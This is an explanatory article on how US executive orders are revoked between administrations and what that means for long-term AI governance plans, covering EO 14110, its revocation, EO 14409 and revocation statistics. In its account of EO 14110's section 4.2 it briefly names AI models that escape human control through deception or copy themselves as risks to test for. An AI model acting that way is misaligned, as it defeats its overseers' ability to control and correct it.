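# How US policy reversals between administrations constrain long-term AI governance plans

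## Plans that need decades and presidents who serve four years

An AI transition plan is a published proposal for how society should handle the development of superintelligent AI, AI that substantially outperforms people at every cognitive task. Many of these plans give the United States a central role, since most frontier AI development happens there and in China, and several need the US government to keep one policy for a decade or more. Americans elect a president every four years, and the whole House of Representatives and about a third of the Senate every two. Such a policy therefore has to be kept by officials who had no part in making it and may have campaigned against it. The record on AI is short and discouraging so far. The main federal order on AI safety, Executive Order 14110, lasted less than fifteen months before a new president revoked it on his first day in office.

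### What one signature can do

An executive order is a signed directive from the president to the executive branch. Any later president can revoke it by signing another. The Constitution doesn't mention executive orders, and no statute gives presidents a general power to issue them. But presidents have issued them since George Washington, and *Executive Orders* (Richards, 2021), a guide for members of Congress, treats the power as settled. A particular order has legal force only if the president is using a power he already holds, either under Article II of the Constitution, which sets out the powers of the presidency, or under a statute in which Congress has delegated the matter to him. A president can't use an order to spend money that Congress hasn't appropriated.

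Executive orders are quick to make. Under a procedure President Kennedy set in 1962, a draft goes to the White House budget office, then the Attorney General for a legal check, the Federal Register for proofreading, and finally the president for signature. In practice other agencies comment too, often over three drafts. But Kennedy's procedure is itself only an executive order with no penalty for skipping steps, and presidents have skipped some.

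An executive order stays in force after the president who issued it leaves office, until a court strikes it down, Congress overrides it or a president revokes it. Revoking an order is as quick as issuing one. A sitting president can normally do it for any reason, "without delay", as Richards puts it, and without consulting Congress or the courts, unless Congress has since written the order into statute. Congress can also cancel many orders, but the president can veto the bill, and Richards cites research suggesting that Congress has modified fewer than 4% of executive orders.

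A dispute about labor notices shows how presidents reverse each other's policies. In April 1992 President George H. W. Bush ordered federal contractors to post notices telling employees that they didn't have to join a union. Clinton revoked the order in February 1993, George W. Bush reinstated the requirement in February 2001, and Obama revoked it again in January 2009. Each reversal came within a month of the inauguration of a president from the other party. Little was at stake in these changes because a contractor can easily take a notice down and put it back up, but a system for tracking AI chips would be much harder to stop and restart.

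The Congressional Research Service's *Executive Orders and Presidential Transitions* (2024) offers a reason for the speed: transition teams may draft orders before the inauguration so that the president can sign them on the first day. It also cautions that an order may not achieve its aim. In his first week, Obama signed an order meant to start closing the detention facility at Guantánamo Bay, which was still open fifteen years later. A president can cancel a predecessor's order with a signature, but needs agencies, money and often Congress to carry out a new one.

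AI policy also uses six other instruments. A statute is an act of Congress, and only a later act can change its text. An agency rule is a binding regulation that a federal agency issues under a statute, usually after public notice and comment. A treaty is a binding agreement between states, though most treaties let a member leave after giving notice. A state law binds companies that do business in that state unless federal law displaces it (preemption). A technical standard is an agreed way of building or testing something, and it becomes binding only when a law or contract refers to it. A company commitment is a firm's promise about its own conduct. For example, Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, says it will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

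### How long each plan needs

The plans differ widely in how much time they need. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is near the long end. It is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley that expects superintelligence built with anything like current methods to be catastrophic. The treaty would have the United States and China lead a coalition to postpone superintelligence until someone knows how to build it safely, which Scher and colleagues say could take decades. Members would ban training runs above 10²⁴ floating-point operations (the arithmetic steps a computer performs) and would approve and monitor runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. To verify compliance, they would locate existing AI chips, track new ones from the factory, and forbid anyone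 to keep a cluster larger than 16 Nvidia H100 chips or their equivalent outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would cover clusters far smaller than the giant data centers. At least at first, inspectors would need continuing physical access to the chips.

The treaty would need continued upkeep. Better algorithms and data get more capability out of the same amount of computation, so a model trained at the permitted ceiling in 2035 would probably be much stronger than one trained at that ceiling today. Scher and colleagues therefore add limits on research into algorithms and allow the thresholds to be changed. A president who neither revoked nor updated the treaty would be letting it weaken. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for such an agreement doesn't yet exist.

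An earlier MIRI agenda, *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), approaches the same goal in steps. Governments would first build an "Off Switch", the technical, legal and institutional means to stop frontier AI development on demand. A global "Halt" would follow at some point, beginning as a short pause and becoming a long moratorium. It would end when the field had justified confidence that development could continue safely, which Barnett and Scher warn might take decades of dedicated research.

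Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, appears to ask for much less. He imagines the NATO countries and China agreeing to a ceiling on training computation for five years while a new organization works out the conditions for raising it. If the members couldn't agree by the deadline, they could extend the arrangement by two years or let it end. But the five years cover only the first stage. If the members do agree, the ceiling rises gradually as they meet the conditions, and Finke gives no date by which that process would finish, so the United States would be committed for longer than if the members had failed to agree.

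In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" and outlines federal legislation instead. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, would have to assess risks, submit to testing and audits, and admit outside evaluators. They would also have to wait before using a new model to build the next one, and the government would control the pace of frontier development as a whole. To do this, a qualified agency would apply capability thresholds, and the government could block training runs inside companies as well as public releases, according to the technology newsletter *AI* (Parekh, 2026).

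These powers have no end date, by design. In his earlier essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei took the Federal Aviation Administration, a permanent agency, as his model. He also complained that Congress can take several years to act while AI changes beyond recognition. So the plan needs a majority in Congress and a president's signature to begin, and then it needs every later administration to staff the agency and let it say no to powerful companies.

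The twenty years after December 2026 include five presidential elections, from 2028 to 2044, and ten congressional elections, from 2028 to 2046. If Finke's first five years began now, they would include one presidential election, and the two-year extension would add a second.

Many of those elections will keep the same party in the White House, and a change of party needn't end every policy, but modest risks compound. Suppose each presidential election has a 20% chance of ending a given policy, independently of the others. The policy's chance of surviving two elections is 0.8², or 64%, and its chance of surviving five is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. For a 90% chance of surviving all five, the risk at each election would have to be only about 2%. The 20% is illustrative, and the risk probably isn't constant. It is likely to be highest at the first change of party, before the policy has built up staff,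 budgets and defenders.

### Continuous enforcement and single acts

Plans differ in how much a gap would damage them, as well as in how long they must last. MIRI's moratorium needs unbroken enforcement, and might achieve very little if it held for only sixteen years out of twenty. Finke reports that the fastest construction of a frontier data center to date took around four months, which is a twelfth of a presidential term. One administration that lifted the limits would therefore give companies ample time to build the facilities and train at least one generation of much larger models. The next administration could restore the limits, but developers would still know the methods. If a developer had published a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained system, copies would also be on computers all over the world.

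A US National Project, one of the scenarios that Barnett and Scher examine, depends instead on one decisive act. The government races to build advanced AI and uses it to gain control over AI development everywhere. If the project succeeded within one administration, the next election would matter much less to it. This durability is an advantage, but it is also much of what makes the idea frightening, because whatever stopped the next president from undoing the project would also stop them from correcting its mistakes. Barnett and Scher rate the scenario as high risk for loss of control, war, and locking in bad values or institutions.

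Most proposals require both a one-time step and continued work. Congress could create Amodei's agency with a single vote, but the agency would protect people only in the years when it tested models. A lapse in testing might be survivable, depending on which models went untested. Governments would also have to maintain the Off Switch after building it, but a president who saw no need for a Halt might keep it anyway because, as Barnett and Scher argue, the same monitoring would help against terrorism and other threats to national security.

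### Why a rule can fail before anyone repeals it

Even before a later president cancels a policy, people who expect the cancellation will act on that expectation. Political scientists and economists discuss this as a problem of credible commitment. A credible commitment is a promise others can rely on because breaking it later would be hard or damaging to whoever broke it. A president can sincerely promise that a rule will last ten years, but that sincerity doesn't help much if the next president could break the promise without consequences.

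Take a developer deciding whether to obey a new testing rule. Suppose that compliance means building a laboratory for $100 million, and that a company without one pays $20 million a year in fines. If the rule is sure to last ten years, ignoring it costs $200 million and the company builds the laboratory. If the company is sure that a new president will scrap the rule after two years, ignoring it costs $40 million and the company pays the fines. In between, the choice depends on the odds. The company faces $40 million in fines before the election and another $160 million if the rule survives, so it should build only if it puts the chance of survival above 37.5%. (This leaves out interest, reputation and any wish to behave well.)

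The rule in this example has failed to produce a laboratory even though nobody has repealed it. Expecting repeal may also make it more likely, because a company that has been paying fines instead of building a laboratory has a strong reason to lobby for repeal, while one that has already built its laboratory has little to gain from repeal and may even want its competitors to bear the same expense.

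Economists call a related problem time inconsistency, which occurs when the best policy for a government to announce today is one it will not want to follow later. This can happen even without an election. A government that wants companies to build the laboratories promises to enforce the rule for a decade. Once they are built, the same government may prefer to waive the tests for a model it badly wants released. Companies that expect this will hesitate to build the laboratories. A change of party makes the problem worse because the new administration would have to keep a promise it did not make.

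A published end date can have much the same effect. Finke observes that developers who are confident governments won't renew a five-year limit can use the remaining time to prepare for a burst of development afterwards, and that the renewal decision gives all interested parties a single occasion to press their case.

An unbreakable commitment isn't necessarily the best one. Finke expects governments to revise their views of AI's risks and benefits faster than their views on most subjects, and he thinks they will hesitate to join an agreement that offers no way out. That hesitation would be reasonable, because a computing ceiling written in 2027 could turn out to be far too high or too low, and making a policy impossible for later presidents to abandon may also prevent them from fixing it.

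Foreign governments face the same calculation as the developer, with more at stake. Under MIRI's draft, China would reveal where its AI chips are, and it couldn't take the information back if Washington withdrew two years later. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) uses game theory to argue that a moratorium can nonetheless serve a state's own interest. In the model, two states each choose to pause or to race, and pausing becomes the better choice once a state thinks the harm from losing control of superintelligence is large enough compared with the gains from winning. In some conditions both states prefer a joint pause to a joint race, but each fears that the other will race while it pauses.

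The argument is helpful, but Roussel and colleagues treat each state as a single actor with one view of the danger, and they themselves stress that the perceived cost is what matters. In the United States, that perception can change on inauguration day without any new evidence about AI. A Chinese government deciding in 2027 whether to admit inspectors would have to guess the views of the presidents who take office in 2029 and 2033, neither of whom will have signed any agreement.

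## How Executive Order 14110 was revoked and what outlasted it

The White House has changed parties once since the US government began setting policy for frontier AI. President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on October 30, 2023, and President Trump revoked it on January 20, 2025. But Trump's officials kept several things that agencies had built under the order, renaming one of them. By the summer of 2026, Trump was asking developers for early access to their strongest models.

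### What Biden's order required

The order's official text, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2023), is 36 pages long and consists mostly of instructions to government departments, with deadlines. *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*, its entry in the AGORA database of AI policy documents, classifies the order as applying mainly to the government. To bind private companies, Biden had to use powers that Congress had already delegated, and he did so in only a few places.

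The main one was section 4.2, which used the Defense Production Act, a law that lets presidents make demands on private industry for national defense. The section directed the Secretary of Commerce to require reports from any company developing a "dual-use foundation model", meaning a large general-purpose model that could seriously threaten security. The order's examples were models that make it much easier for non-experts to build biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, that automate powerful cyberattacks, or that escape human control through deception. A model counted even if its developer had added safeguards against such uses.

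Companies had to report their training plans, who held the model's weights, how those weights were protected, and how the model performed in red-team tests, in which testers attack a system to find its flaws. Until official guidance on those tests existed, companies had to report the results of any tests they had already run covering biological weapons, finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities, influencing real or virtual events, and whether the model could copy itself.

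Biden left the Secretary of Commerce to decide which models and computing clusters were large enough to count, and to keep updating the answer. In the meantime the duty applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or more than 10²³ if the training data were mainly biological sequences. Owners of large computing clusters had to report their location and total power if they could perform 10²⁰ operations per second. Running at its theoretical maximum, a cluster of that size would take about twelve days to perform 10²⁶ operations. (Real training runs fall well short of the maximum, so they take longer.)

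Section 4.2 did not let the government stop a training run or a release. If a company's tests produced alarming results, the section required only that the company report them.

The order affected cloud companies less directly. Biden instructed the Commerce Department to propose regulations requiring American cloud providers to report foreign customers who trained large models and to make their foreign resellers verify customers' identities. These provisions bound the department immediately, but would bind companies only if the department finalized the regulations.

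The rest of the order assigned work to federal officials. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that develops measurement methods and technical standards, had 270 days to write guidelines for testing AI systems. The Energy Department also had 270 days to plan tools for checking whether models could contribute to nuclear, biological or chemical threats. The White House science office had 180 days to write a framework for sellers of synthetic DNA to screen their orders. Agencies that funded life-science research would then require grantees to buy from sellers who followed the framework.

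The order gave the budget office 150 days to write guidance on the government's own use of AI. Each agency would then appoint a chief AI officer within 60 days, and the largest agencies would set up internal AI governance boards. Agencies would have to follow minimum practices when their use of AI affected people's rights or safety. These could include checking data quality, monitoring systems after deployment, and letting people appeal to a human. The order exempted independent regulatory agencies such as the Federal Communications Commission, which Biden could only encourage to help.

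### Revocation, review and a new plan

Trump revoked the order through Executive Order 14148, which canceled a long list of Biden's actions. A note in CounselStack's copy of the US Code places the revocation at section 2(ggg), the fifty-ninth item on the list. The revocation ended the president's instructions to the agencies but didn't by itself undo what they had already done. Any guidance they had published, staff they had hired or agreements they had signed because of Biden's order were still in place the next day.

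Three days later Trump signed Executive Order 14179, which dealt with what agencies had already done under 14110. Section 5, printed in the Federal Register (2025), required his science adviser, his adviser on AI and cryptocurrency and his national security adviser to review all of those actions, including policies, directives and regulations. They had to identify any that conflicted with the new policy of removing barriers to AI development, so that agencies could revise or rescind them. In *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (The White House, 2025), a later order about state AI laws, Trump credits 14179 with revoking 14110, although 14148 had already done so. The mix-up is understandable, since the review probably affected what agencies did afterwards more than the revocation did.

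Trump could revoke all of Executive Order 14110 without a close review of its contents, but to undo the work done under it, officials had to examine specific actions and decide that each one was an obstacle to their goals. They could leave in place any action they supported or didn't care about.

Executive Order 14179 also called for an action plan, and the administration published it as *Winning the Race* on July 23, 2025. This AI Action Plan contains more than 90 policy actions, and Trump signed three further executive orders when he announced it. Such a plan sets out what the administration wants agencies to do, but they can carry it out only under the legal powers they already have.

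### What became of each part

The reporting duty fared worst because it rested on a president's instruction to the Secretary of Commerce, which Trump withdrew. A finished agency rule would be more durable, since it stays in force until the agency repeals it, even if a president revokes the order that prompted it. The Defense Production Act is still law, and a later president could use it to demand the same reports, but they would describe the models and clusters of that later date. Officials who wanted to know what companies had trained in the meantime would have to reconstruct that record.

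The revocation also ended the order's instructions on cloud providers, which had extended Executive Order 13984. Trump had signed that earlier order on January 19, 2021, his last full day in office, to stop foreign hackers from renting American computing power anonymously. Biden kept it, and it remained in effect after Trump revoked 14110.

The government's AI officers also had protection, because the duties Biden gave them came partly from Executive Order 13960, which Trump had signed in December 2020 to promote trustworthy AI in federal agencies. The new administration therefore had no partisan reason to abolish them, and its AI Action Plan recommended that agencies coordinate their adoption of AI mainly through the council of chief AI officers. The lists of AI uses that agencies publish were more secure because Congress had required them in the Advancing American AI Act. Biden's order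 only directed the budget office to issue yearly instructions for the lists, so Trump could change the instructions but not repeal the act.

The plan for screening synthetic DNA also came back. In the AI Action Plan, the administration proposed requiring institutions that receive federal research money to use DNA suppliers that screen their orders and verify their customers. It asked for more than Biden's order had, because it also wanted a way to enforce the requirement, while the order had suggested that a supplier's own attestation could be enough.

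Timing explains much of what else outlasted the order. Biden gave agencies less than a year for most tasks, so those deadlines had passed before Trump took office. Revoking the order didn't withdraw reports that agencies had already submitted, and companies could go on using testing guidelines that had already been published. Tasks that depended on earlier steps were more vulnerable to the revocation. Federal officials had 270 days to write guidelines for finding government data that could help someone build weapons, and then another 180 days to review the data. If they used all of that time, the review was due on January 22, 2025, two days after the revocation. The guidance for labeling the government's own digital content depended on two earlier steps, and officials could have issued it as late as June 2025 without missing a deadline.

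In one provision of the order, Biden tried to set a minimum lifespan for a policy. He directed the General Services Administration, which manages federal purchasing, to write a framework for giving certain AI products, such as chatbots, priority in security approval. The framework was due by late January 2024 and was to apply for at least two years, a full year into the next presidential term, but the provision could not bind Trump to keep it.

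### The safety institute

The body that tests frontier models survived the change of administration better than most of the policy around it. Biden's order called for guidance and benchmarks for evaluating dangerous capabilities, and in November 2023 the Commerce Department created the US AI Safety Institute within NIST to do much of that work. In August 2024 the institute signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to major new models before and after release. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). By June 2026 CAISI had agreements to review models from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI.

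The government was reviewing models from more companies after the reversal than before it. It probably helped that the agreements were voluntary, so they needed neither Biden's order nor the Defense Production Act. It probably also helped that the institute belonged to a much older agency with its own staff and budget, and that its work suited the new administration, which disliked talk of AI safety but took national security seriously. The AI Action Plan gave CAISI the lead in evaluating frontier models for national security risks.

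The arrangement lasted partly because it required little of its participants. Companies could decline to sign or stop cooperating. The Commerce Department had created the institute without an act of Congress, so it could rename it without one and presumably could have closed it. CAISI survived because the new administration found it useful, which foreign governments and companies had reason to consider when deciding how far to rely on American testing.

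### A partial return in June 2026

On June 2, 2026, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (The White House, 2026), 498 days after he revoked Biden's order. That gap is longer than the time Biden's order was in force and about four times as long as the fastest data center construction that Finke describes.

Officials' concern about one model, Mythos, prompted the order, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Trump signs AI order giving government access to powerful models* (2026). Anthropic had held Mythos back because it was so good at exposing vulnerabilities in critical systems. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* describes an earlier draft that gave the government 90 days with each model. Trump declined to sign it in May, then signed a version with 30 days in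 June.

The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) calls the order a "marked change" from a largely hands-off approach. Trump presents it as continuity, and in its opening section he praises his administration for "slashing the bureaucratic constraints" that Biden had placed on developers. His version has some merit, since the order forces no developer to do anything. But in January 2025 his administration was looking for obstacles to remove, and by June 2026, with no election in between, it wanted officials to examine certain models before most people could use them. Policy is therefore at risk between presidential elections as well as at them, because an event can lead a government to change course in the middle of a term, toward more oversight as well as less.

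Under the scheme, officials build classified tests of a model's cyber capabilities and set the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the government's codebreaking and cybersecurity agency, decides which models qualify. A developer may ask whether a model it is still building will qualify. If the model will qualify, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners". The government and the developer choose those partners together, so that operators of critical infrastructure, for example, can find and fix their weaknesses early.

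In the order's text, the 30 days fall before a model's release to the trusted partners, though news reports generally describe them as falling before public release. The partners would usually get the model before the public, so officials could have more than 30 days' warning before public release. But 30 days is a maximum, and a developer that offered three would still comply with the order. Officials had until August 1, 2026, to design the framework, as the law firm Morrison Foerster notes in *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*.

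### The two orders side by side

Executive Order 14409 is three pages long in the Federal Register (*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026), a twelfth the length of Biden's order, and leaves out most of the subjects his order covered. The table compares the provisions that matter most for frontier developers and for the government's own systems.

| Subject | Executive Order 14110 (Biden, 2023) | Executive Order 14409 (Trump, 2026) |
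|---|---|---|
| Duty on developers | Compulsory reports to the Commerce Department under the Defense Production Act | None; developers may join a voluntary framework |
| Models covered | Training above 10²⁶ operations (10²³ for mainly biological data), until Commerce set other conditions | Models the NSA director designates, using classified tests |
| What officials receive | Training plans, security measures and the company's own test results | Access to the model itself, for up to 30 days |
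| Dangers in view | Biological, chemical and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of human control | Cyberattacks |
| Computing clusters | Owners report location and capacity above 10²⁰ operations per second | No provision |
| Licensing of models | No provision for it | Section 3(c) rules out reading the order as authority for it |
| Officials in charge of frontier models | Commerce Department, with NIST writing the test guidance | Treasury, NSA and the federal cybersecurity agency, with NIST in a consulting role |
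| Government's own systems | AI officers, governance boards and minimum practices for risky uses | Stronger cyber defenses and a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities |

Biden's order required companies to report on their own tests, so officials would have relied on each company's account and learned little if it had tested little. Trump's scheme lets officials examine the model themselves, which is much more informative, but only if the developer agrees. Amodei's proposed legislation would go considerably further than either, with compulsory testing and a power to block training runs.

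The thresholds have different weaknesses. A developer, or an outsider with a decent estimate of the company's computing power, could calculate in advance whether a training run would pass 10²⁶ operations. But as methods improve, stronger models can be trained below a fixed number, a weakness that Scher and colleagues tried to repair in their draft treaty. A threshold based on what a model can do avoids that problem. However, a future NSA director could raise the level until almost no model qualified, without any president revoking anything, and because Trump's version is classified, the public might never find out.

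The two orders have more in common on cyberattacks than the rhetoric about them suggests. Biden's definition of a dangerous model covered any that could automatically find and exploit software vulnerabilities, the same ability that worried officials about Mythos. Developers whose models passed the computing threshold would have had to report their test results on that ability. Biden also ordered the Defense and Homeland Security departments to try using language models to find and fix flaws in critical government software. Trump's clearinghouse has a similar purpose on a larger scale. It would coordinate the search for vulnerabilities with AI companies and infrastructure operators, then help distribute the patches. Both presidents also ordered the government to hire more technical staff.

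Executive Order 14409 doesn't address biological weapons or loss of control, and it doesn't mention CAISI. CAISI's parent agency, NIST, has only a consulting role, while the intelligence and security agencies make the decisions. CAISI can still test models under its own agreements, but the government's newest scheme for frontier models doesn't depend on it.

Section 3(c) of Trump's Executive Order 14409 rules out a licensing system, though Biden hadn't created one either. Its practical use is to reassure developers that a voluntary scheme won't become compulsory, but a later president who wanted licensing could revoke the order and ask Congress for the power.

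It's hard to guess which design would last longer under a hostile successor. A voluntary scheme gives a new president little reason to revoke it on the first day, and companies that dislike it can stay out instead of lobbying against it. But companies can also leave, so while Biden's reporting duty needed a presidential signature to end it, Trump's framework could end in practice if three or four companies lost interest or decided that 30 days was too long to wait in a close race.

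### A new word and a new task force

On September 29, 2026, Trump signed Executive Order 14434, which directs agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" and "AI" with "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in their letters, websites, reports and policy documents. Stanciuc reported in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (2026) that the old term sounded fake to Trump. He had asked his social media followers to vote on two alternatives.

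The order has little legal effect. Dickey explains in *AI by any other name?* that agencies needn't rewrite existing regulations or contracts, and that the order doesn't change the wording of statutes. The order defines "Super Intelligence" using the existing definition of artificial intelligence in section 9401(3) of title 15 of the US Code, which covers roughly any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals that humans have set, including an email spam filter. Researchers use "superintelligence" to mean something far different, so a treaty or bill that used the word without defining it could now cause confusion.

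Biden had used the same section of the U.S. Code to define AI in Executive Order 14110, so Congress's definition has survived the order's revocation and the change of name. Trump gave his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days to propose new statutory language, but only Congress can enact it.

Agencies have mostly complied, but even this simple change has been uneven. Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, found a State Department page that calls a program its flagship effort on Super Intelligence and then uses "AI" four times. Half of the twelve science projects in an Energy Department announcement still had "AI" in their descriptions. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed his own order telling state agencies to keep the old term.

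A more consequential step came a few days later, when Trump put the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force, as the Associated Press reported in Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead new 'Super Intelligence'* (2026). The task force adopted its charter in mid-October, according to Gold's *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (2026). It began on a 120-day timetable and told AI companies to report incidents, according to Stan's *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (2026). Less than two years earlier, Trump had canceled a different reporting requirement for AI companies. The reports Biden required would have covered a model's training and testing and could have reached officials before anything went wrong, while incident reports can arrive only afterwards.

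## How often presidents revoke their predecessors' orders

A planner who looked only at Executive Order 14110 would overestimate the usual risk of revocation. *Executive action that lasts* (Lowande and Poznansky, 2024) examined nearly 6,500 executive orders signed between 1937 and January 2021 and found that about 74% had never been formally revoked. The chance of revocation in the next full presidential term was 11%, and a successor from the other party raised it by only about 4.5 percentage points.

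But many old orders remain in force only because nobody has cancelled them. In 1986 President Reagan revoked more than 360 orders with a single order, and his White House described them all as obsolete or inactive. An average that includes hundreds of such orders overstates how likely an active, disputed policy is to survive.

### Which orders presidents revoke

In *To Revoke or Not Revoke* (2017), Vanderbilt University political scientist Sharece Thrower examined why some orders last longer than others. Thrower used survival analysis, a method medical researchers use to study how long patients live. The data run from 1937 to 2013 and track each order from signing to revocation. An order still in force in 2013 counts as having lasted at least until then. Thrower looked at both traits fixed at signing and political conditions that changed from year to year.

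*Between Two Fires*, a follow-up study of orders from 1955 to 2013, lists the traits that protected orders in Thrower's results. Orders lasted longer if the president signed them while the other party controlled Congress, probably because presidents write more moderate orders in that situation. They also lasted longer if they rested on a statute or concerned foreign policy. They were more vulnerable when the sitting president was ideologically far from the one who had signed them.

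Some of these findings are more robust than others. Lowande and Poznansky rechecked Thrower's data and found 65 revocations credited to the wrong president. Correcting these errors barely changed the results, but adding or dropping control variables changed them greatly. A trait that seemed to protect orders in one model could seem to endanger them in another. Disagreement between the two presidents was the most consistent predictor of revocation, so planners can learn most about an order's prospects by estimating how much the next president will dislike it.

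*Between Two Fires* also finds that the odds of a president revoking a predecessor's order were 86% lower when the other party controlled Congress, which can punish a president through hearings, budgets and confirmations. This protection tends to be missing when the presidency changes party, which is when orders are most at risk. In all six such changes since 1993, the new president's party controlled both houses at the start, though twice only through the vice president's tie-breaking vote in the Senate.

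Lowande and Poznansky also consider a trait that matters for AI plans: whether an order does something hard to undo, such as selling land, moving property or reassigning staff. Presidents revoked 21% of these orders and 30% of the others. Sometimes an order's effects outlast its revocation. In 2015 President Obama recalled certain military equipment from local police forces, including grenade launchers and tracked armored vehicles. Trump revoked the order in 2017, but the Defense Department had already scrapped much of the equipment, and the Michigan National Guard had blown up the old vehicles in target practice. Lowande and Poznansky found that Trump's revocation had no practical effect on what the police received.

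The difficulty of undoing some effects of an order probably helps explain why testing guidelines published under Executive Order 14110 outlasted it while its reporting requirement didn't. Orders with hard-to-undo effects have become rarer, falling from a majority until the early 1950s to about one in five since the Reagan years.

### A faster pace since 2021

Until recently, new presidents reversed few orders in their first weeks. Schar School's *A Study of Presidential Power* (2017) reports James Pfiffner and Josh Lee's count of reversals in each new president's first 30 days. Nine presidents reversed three orders or fewer, and Obama set the record with eight. The yearly number of reversals didn't differ much when the presidency changed parties.

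Biden then revoked 31 of Trump's orders in under three weeks, according to *Why Revoking Trump's Executive Orders Isn't Enough To Undo Their Effects* (2021). Half of the 42 orders he signed in his first 100 days were aimed directly at revoking Trump's actions, according to Ballotpedia's *Summary of Trump's first term executive orders on the administrative state* (2024). On his first day back in office, Trump overturned 78 of Biden's orders and other directives, by a Bowdoin College student publication's count.

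Trump signed 220 executive orders in his first term, and by January 2025 he and Biden had revoked 72 of them, or 33%. Trump revoked at least five himself, including his first travel ban, which he replaced within six weeks, and an ethics order for his own appointees, which he withdrew on his last full day in office. Without those five, the share is about 30%, roughly twice what we would expect from a successor from the other party, based on the long record. The next president will also have many orders to revoke, since Trump signed 217 in the first ten months of his second term.

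Whether Biden revoked one of Trump's orders depended heavily on its subject. On his first day, he used a single order to revoke eight of Trump's orders on energy, the environment and infrastructure permits. But all six of Trump's orders on Venezuela sanctions and all five on Iran sanctions were still in effect in January 2025, which fits Thrower's finding about foreign policy. Biden also revoked Trump's orders against the Chinese apps TikTok and WeChat, but kept a broader 2019 order on securing the supply chain for communications technology.

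Presidents may make choices like the last one because they want to keep a power even if they dislike how a predecessor used it. "If something gives presidents power, they'd generally like to hold on to it," Thrower said in the 2021 article.

### The Mexico City policy

The Mexico City policy is close to a worst case for durability, because presidents have reversed it at all six changes of party since 1993. The Reagan administration announced it at a 1984 population conference in Mexico City. It required foreign organizations that received American family planning money to certify that they wouldn't perform or promote abortion as a method of family planning, even with money from other sources. *The Mexico City Policy* (2017), an explainer that the health policy organization KFF has kept up to date, lists the reversals: Clinton rescinded the policy in 1993, George W. Bush reinstated it in 2001,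 Obama rescinded it in 2009, Trump reinstated and expanded it in 2017, Biden rescinded it in 2021, and Trump reinstated it in January 2025.

Presidents have mostly made these well-known reversals through memoranda, which are signed directives much like executive orders. Most counts of revoked orders therefore leave them out.

The policy keeps changing because the parties disagree about the goal itself, and their supporters notice whether a new president acts. It is also easy for a president to reverse because it is a condition on grants, so there is nothing to dismantle. The changes are much harder on clinics, which have to reorganize their services or lose their funding every few years.

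The policy has also expanded as presidents have repeatedly revoked and reinstated it. In its early years it applied to family planning funds of roughly $300 million to $600 million a year. Trump's 2017 version covered more than $7 billion in health aid, and KFF estimates that the version his administration issued in January 2026 could affect almost $40 billion. The new version covers most non-military foreign aid and also restricts work on diversity and gender identity. A party that expects its opponents to revoke the policy when they return to power has little reason to moderate it, and may prefer to get as much from it as possible while it lasts.

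This time the State Department issued the policy as three final rules in the Federal Register, which took effect on February 26, 2026. The Guttmacher Institute, which studies reproductive health, points out that this process is usually reserved for domestic policy. A later president who wants to remove the rules will probably need to do more than sign a memorandum.

### The AI orders Biden kept

Trump signed two executive orders on AI in his first term. Executive Order 13859, from February 2019, concerned American leadership in AI, and Executive Order 13960 concerned agencies' own use of AI. Biden revoked dozens of Trump's other orders but kept both of these, and he later built on the second.

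Disagreement between the presidents explains better than Thrower's protective traits why Trump's two orders survived a change of party and Executive Order 14110 didn't. Biden also wanted the United States to lead in AI and agencies to use it responsibly, so Trump's orders were useful to him. Executive Order 14110 put duties on private companies, and the incoming administration regarded those duties as obstacles. Thrower's traits don't explain the difference, because the president's opponents held the House of Representatives when he signed each of the three orders, and the most demanding section of Biden's order rested on a statute.

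This comparison is discouraging for most AI transition plans, which need limits on developers much more than encouragement for research. But an order on frontier AI may not follow the same pattern as the Mexico City policy, because the parties' positions on abortion have been stable for forty years, while Trump's position on testing frontier models changed within eighteen months. An AI order written today is probably more likely to be revoked than the average order and less likely than the Mexico City policy, though one revocation of one major order is very thin evidence for saying by how much.

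### Survival over several elections

A simple formula converts these rates into an order's chance of lasting through a long plan. Let q be the chance that a presidential election changes the party in the White House, and r the chance that the new president then revokes the order. The order is revoked after a given election only if both happen, which has probability qr, so its chance of surviving n elections is (1 − qr)ⁿ.

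The presidency changed parties in six of the nine elections from 1992 to 2024, so q, the chance of a change in party, is about 0.67. For r, the chance of reversal, the record since 1937 suggests roughly 0.15, and Trump's first-term orders suggest 0.33. The Mexico City policy was reversed in six out of six cases, but six cases are too few to show that reversal is certain, so 0.9 is a reasonable value of r for a fiercely contested policy.

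| Kind of order | r | Survives one election | Survives two | Survives five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average order since 1937 | 0.15 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.59 |
| Ordinary order at the recent rate | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.61 | 0.29 |
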